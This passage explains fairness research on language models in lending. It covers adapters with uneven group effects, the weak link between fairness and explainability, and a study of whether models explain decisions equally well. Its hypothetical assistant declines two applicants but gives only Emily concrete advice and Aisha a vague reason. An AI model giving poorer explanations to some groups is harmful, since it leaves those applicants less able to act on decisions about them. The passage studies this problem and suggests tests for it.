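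Gains can also be uneven across groups. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of research at a workshop on trustworthy language technology, describes a 2024 study of adapters, small trainable modules that developers add to a model. Models with adapters classified text about as accurately as fully fine-tuned ones and took less time to train, but the adapters' effect on fairness varied by group, which a lender comparing only accuracy and training time would miss.

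The review cites another 2024 study in which methods that improved either fairness or explainability did not consistently improve the other. One would expect this if the two have different causes. For example, removing names from applications can make decisions more equal without making the stated reasons any truer.

Explanations can be unfair too. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether models justify their decisions equally well for different groups. The assistant might correctly decline both Emily and Aisha, but tell Emily exactly which debt to repay and Aisha only that she doesn't meet the criteria. A test that compared decisions would find no gap, and both reasons might be true. The study suggests that fine-tuning on balanced pairs of explanations could reduce differences in style that prompting can't, but it relied on automatic scores that, by its own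 account, people still need to check. In its paired test, the lender could also have staff who can't see the names judge which letter would be more useful to the applicant.
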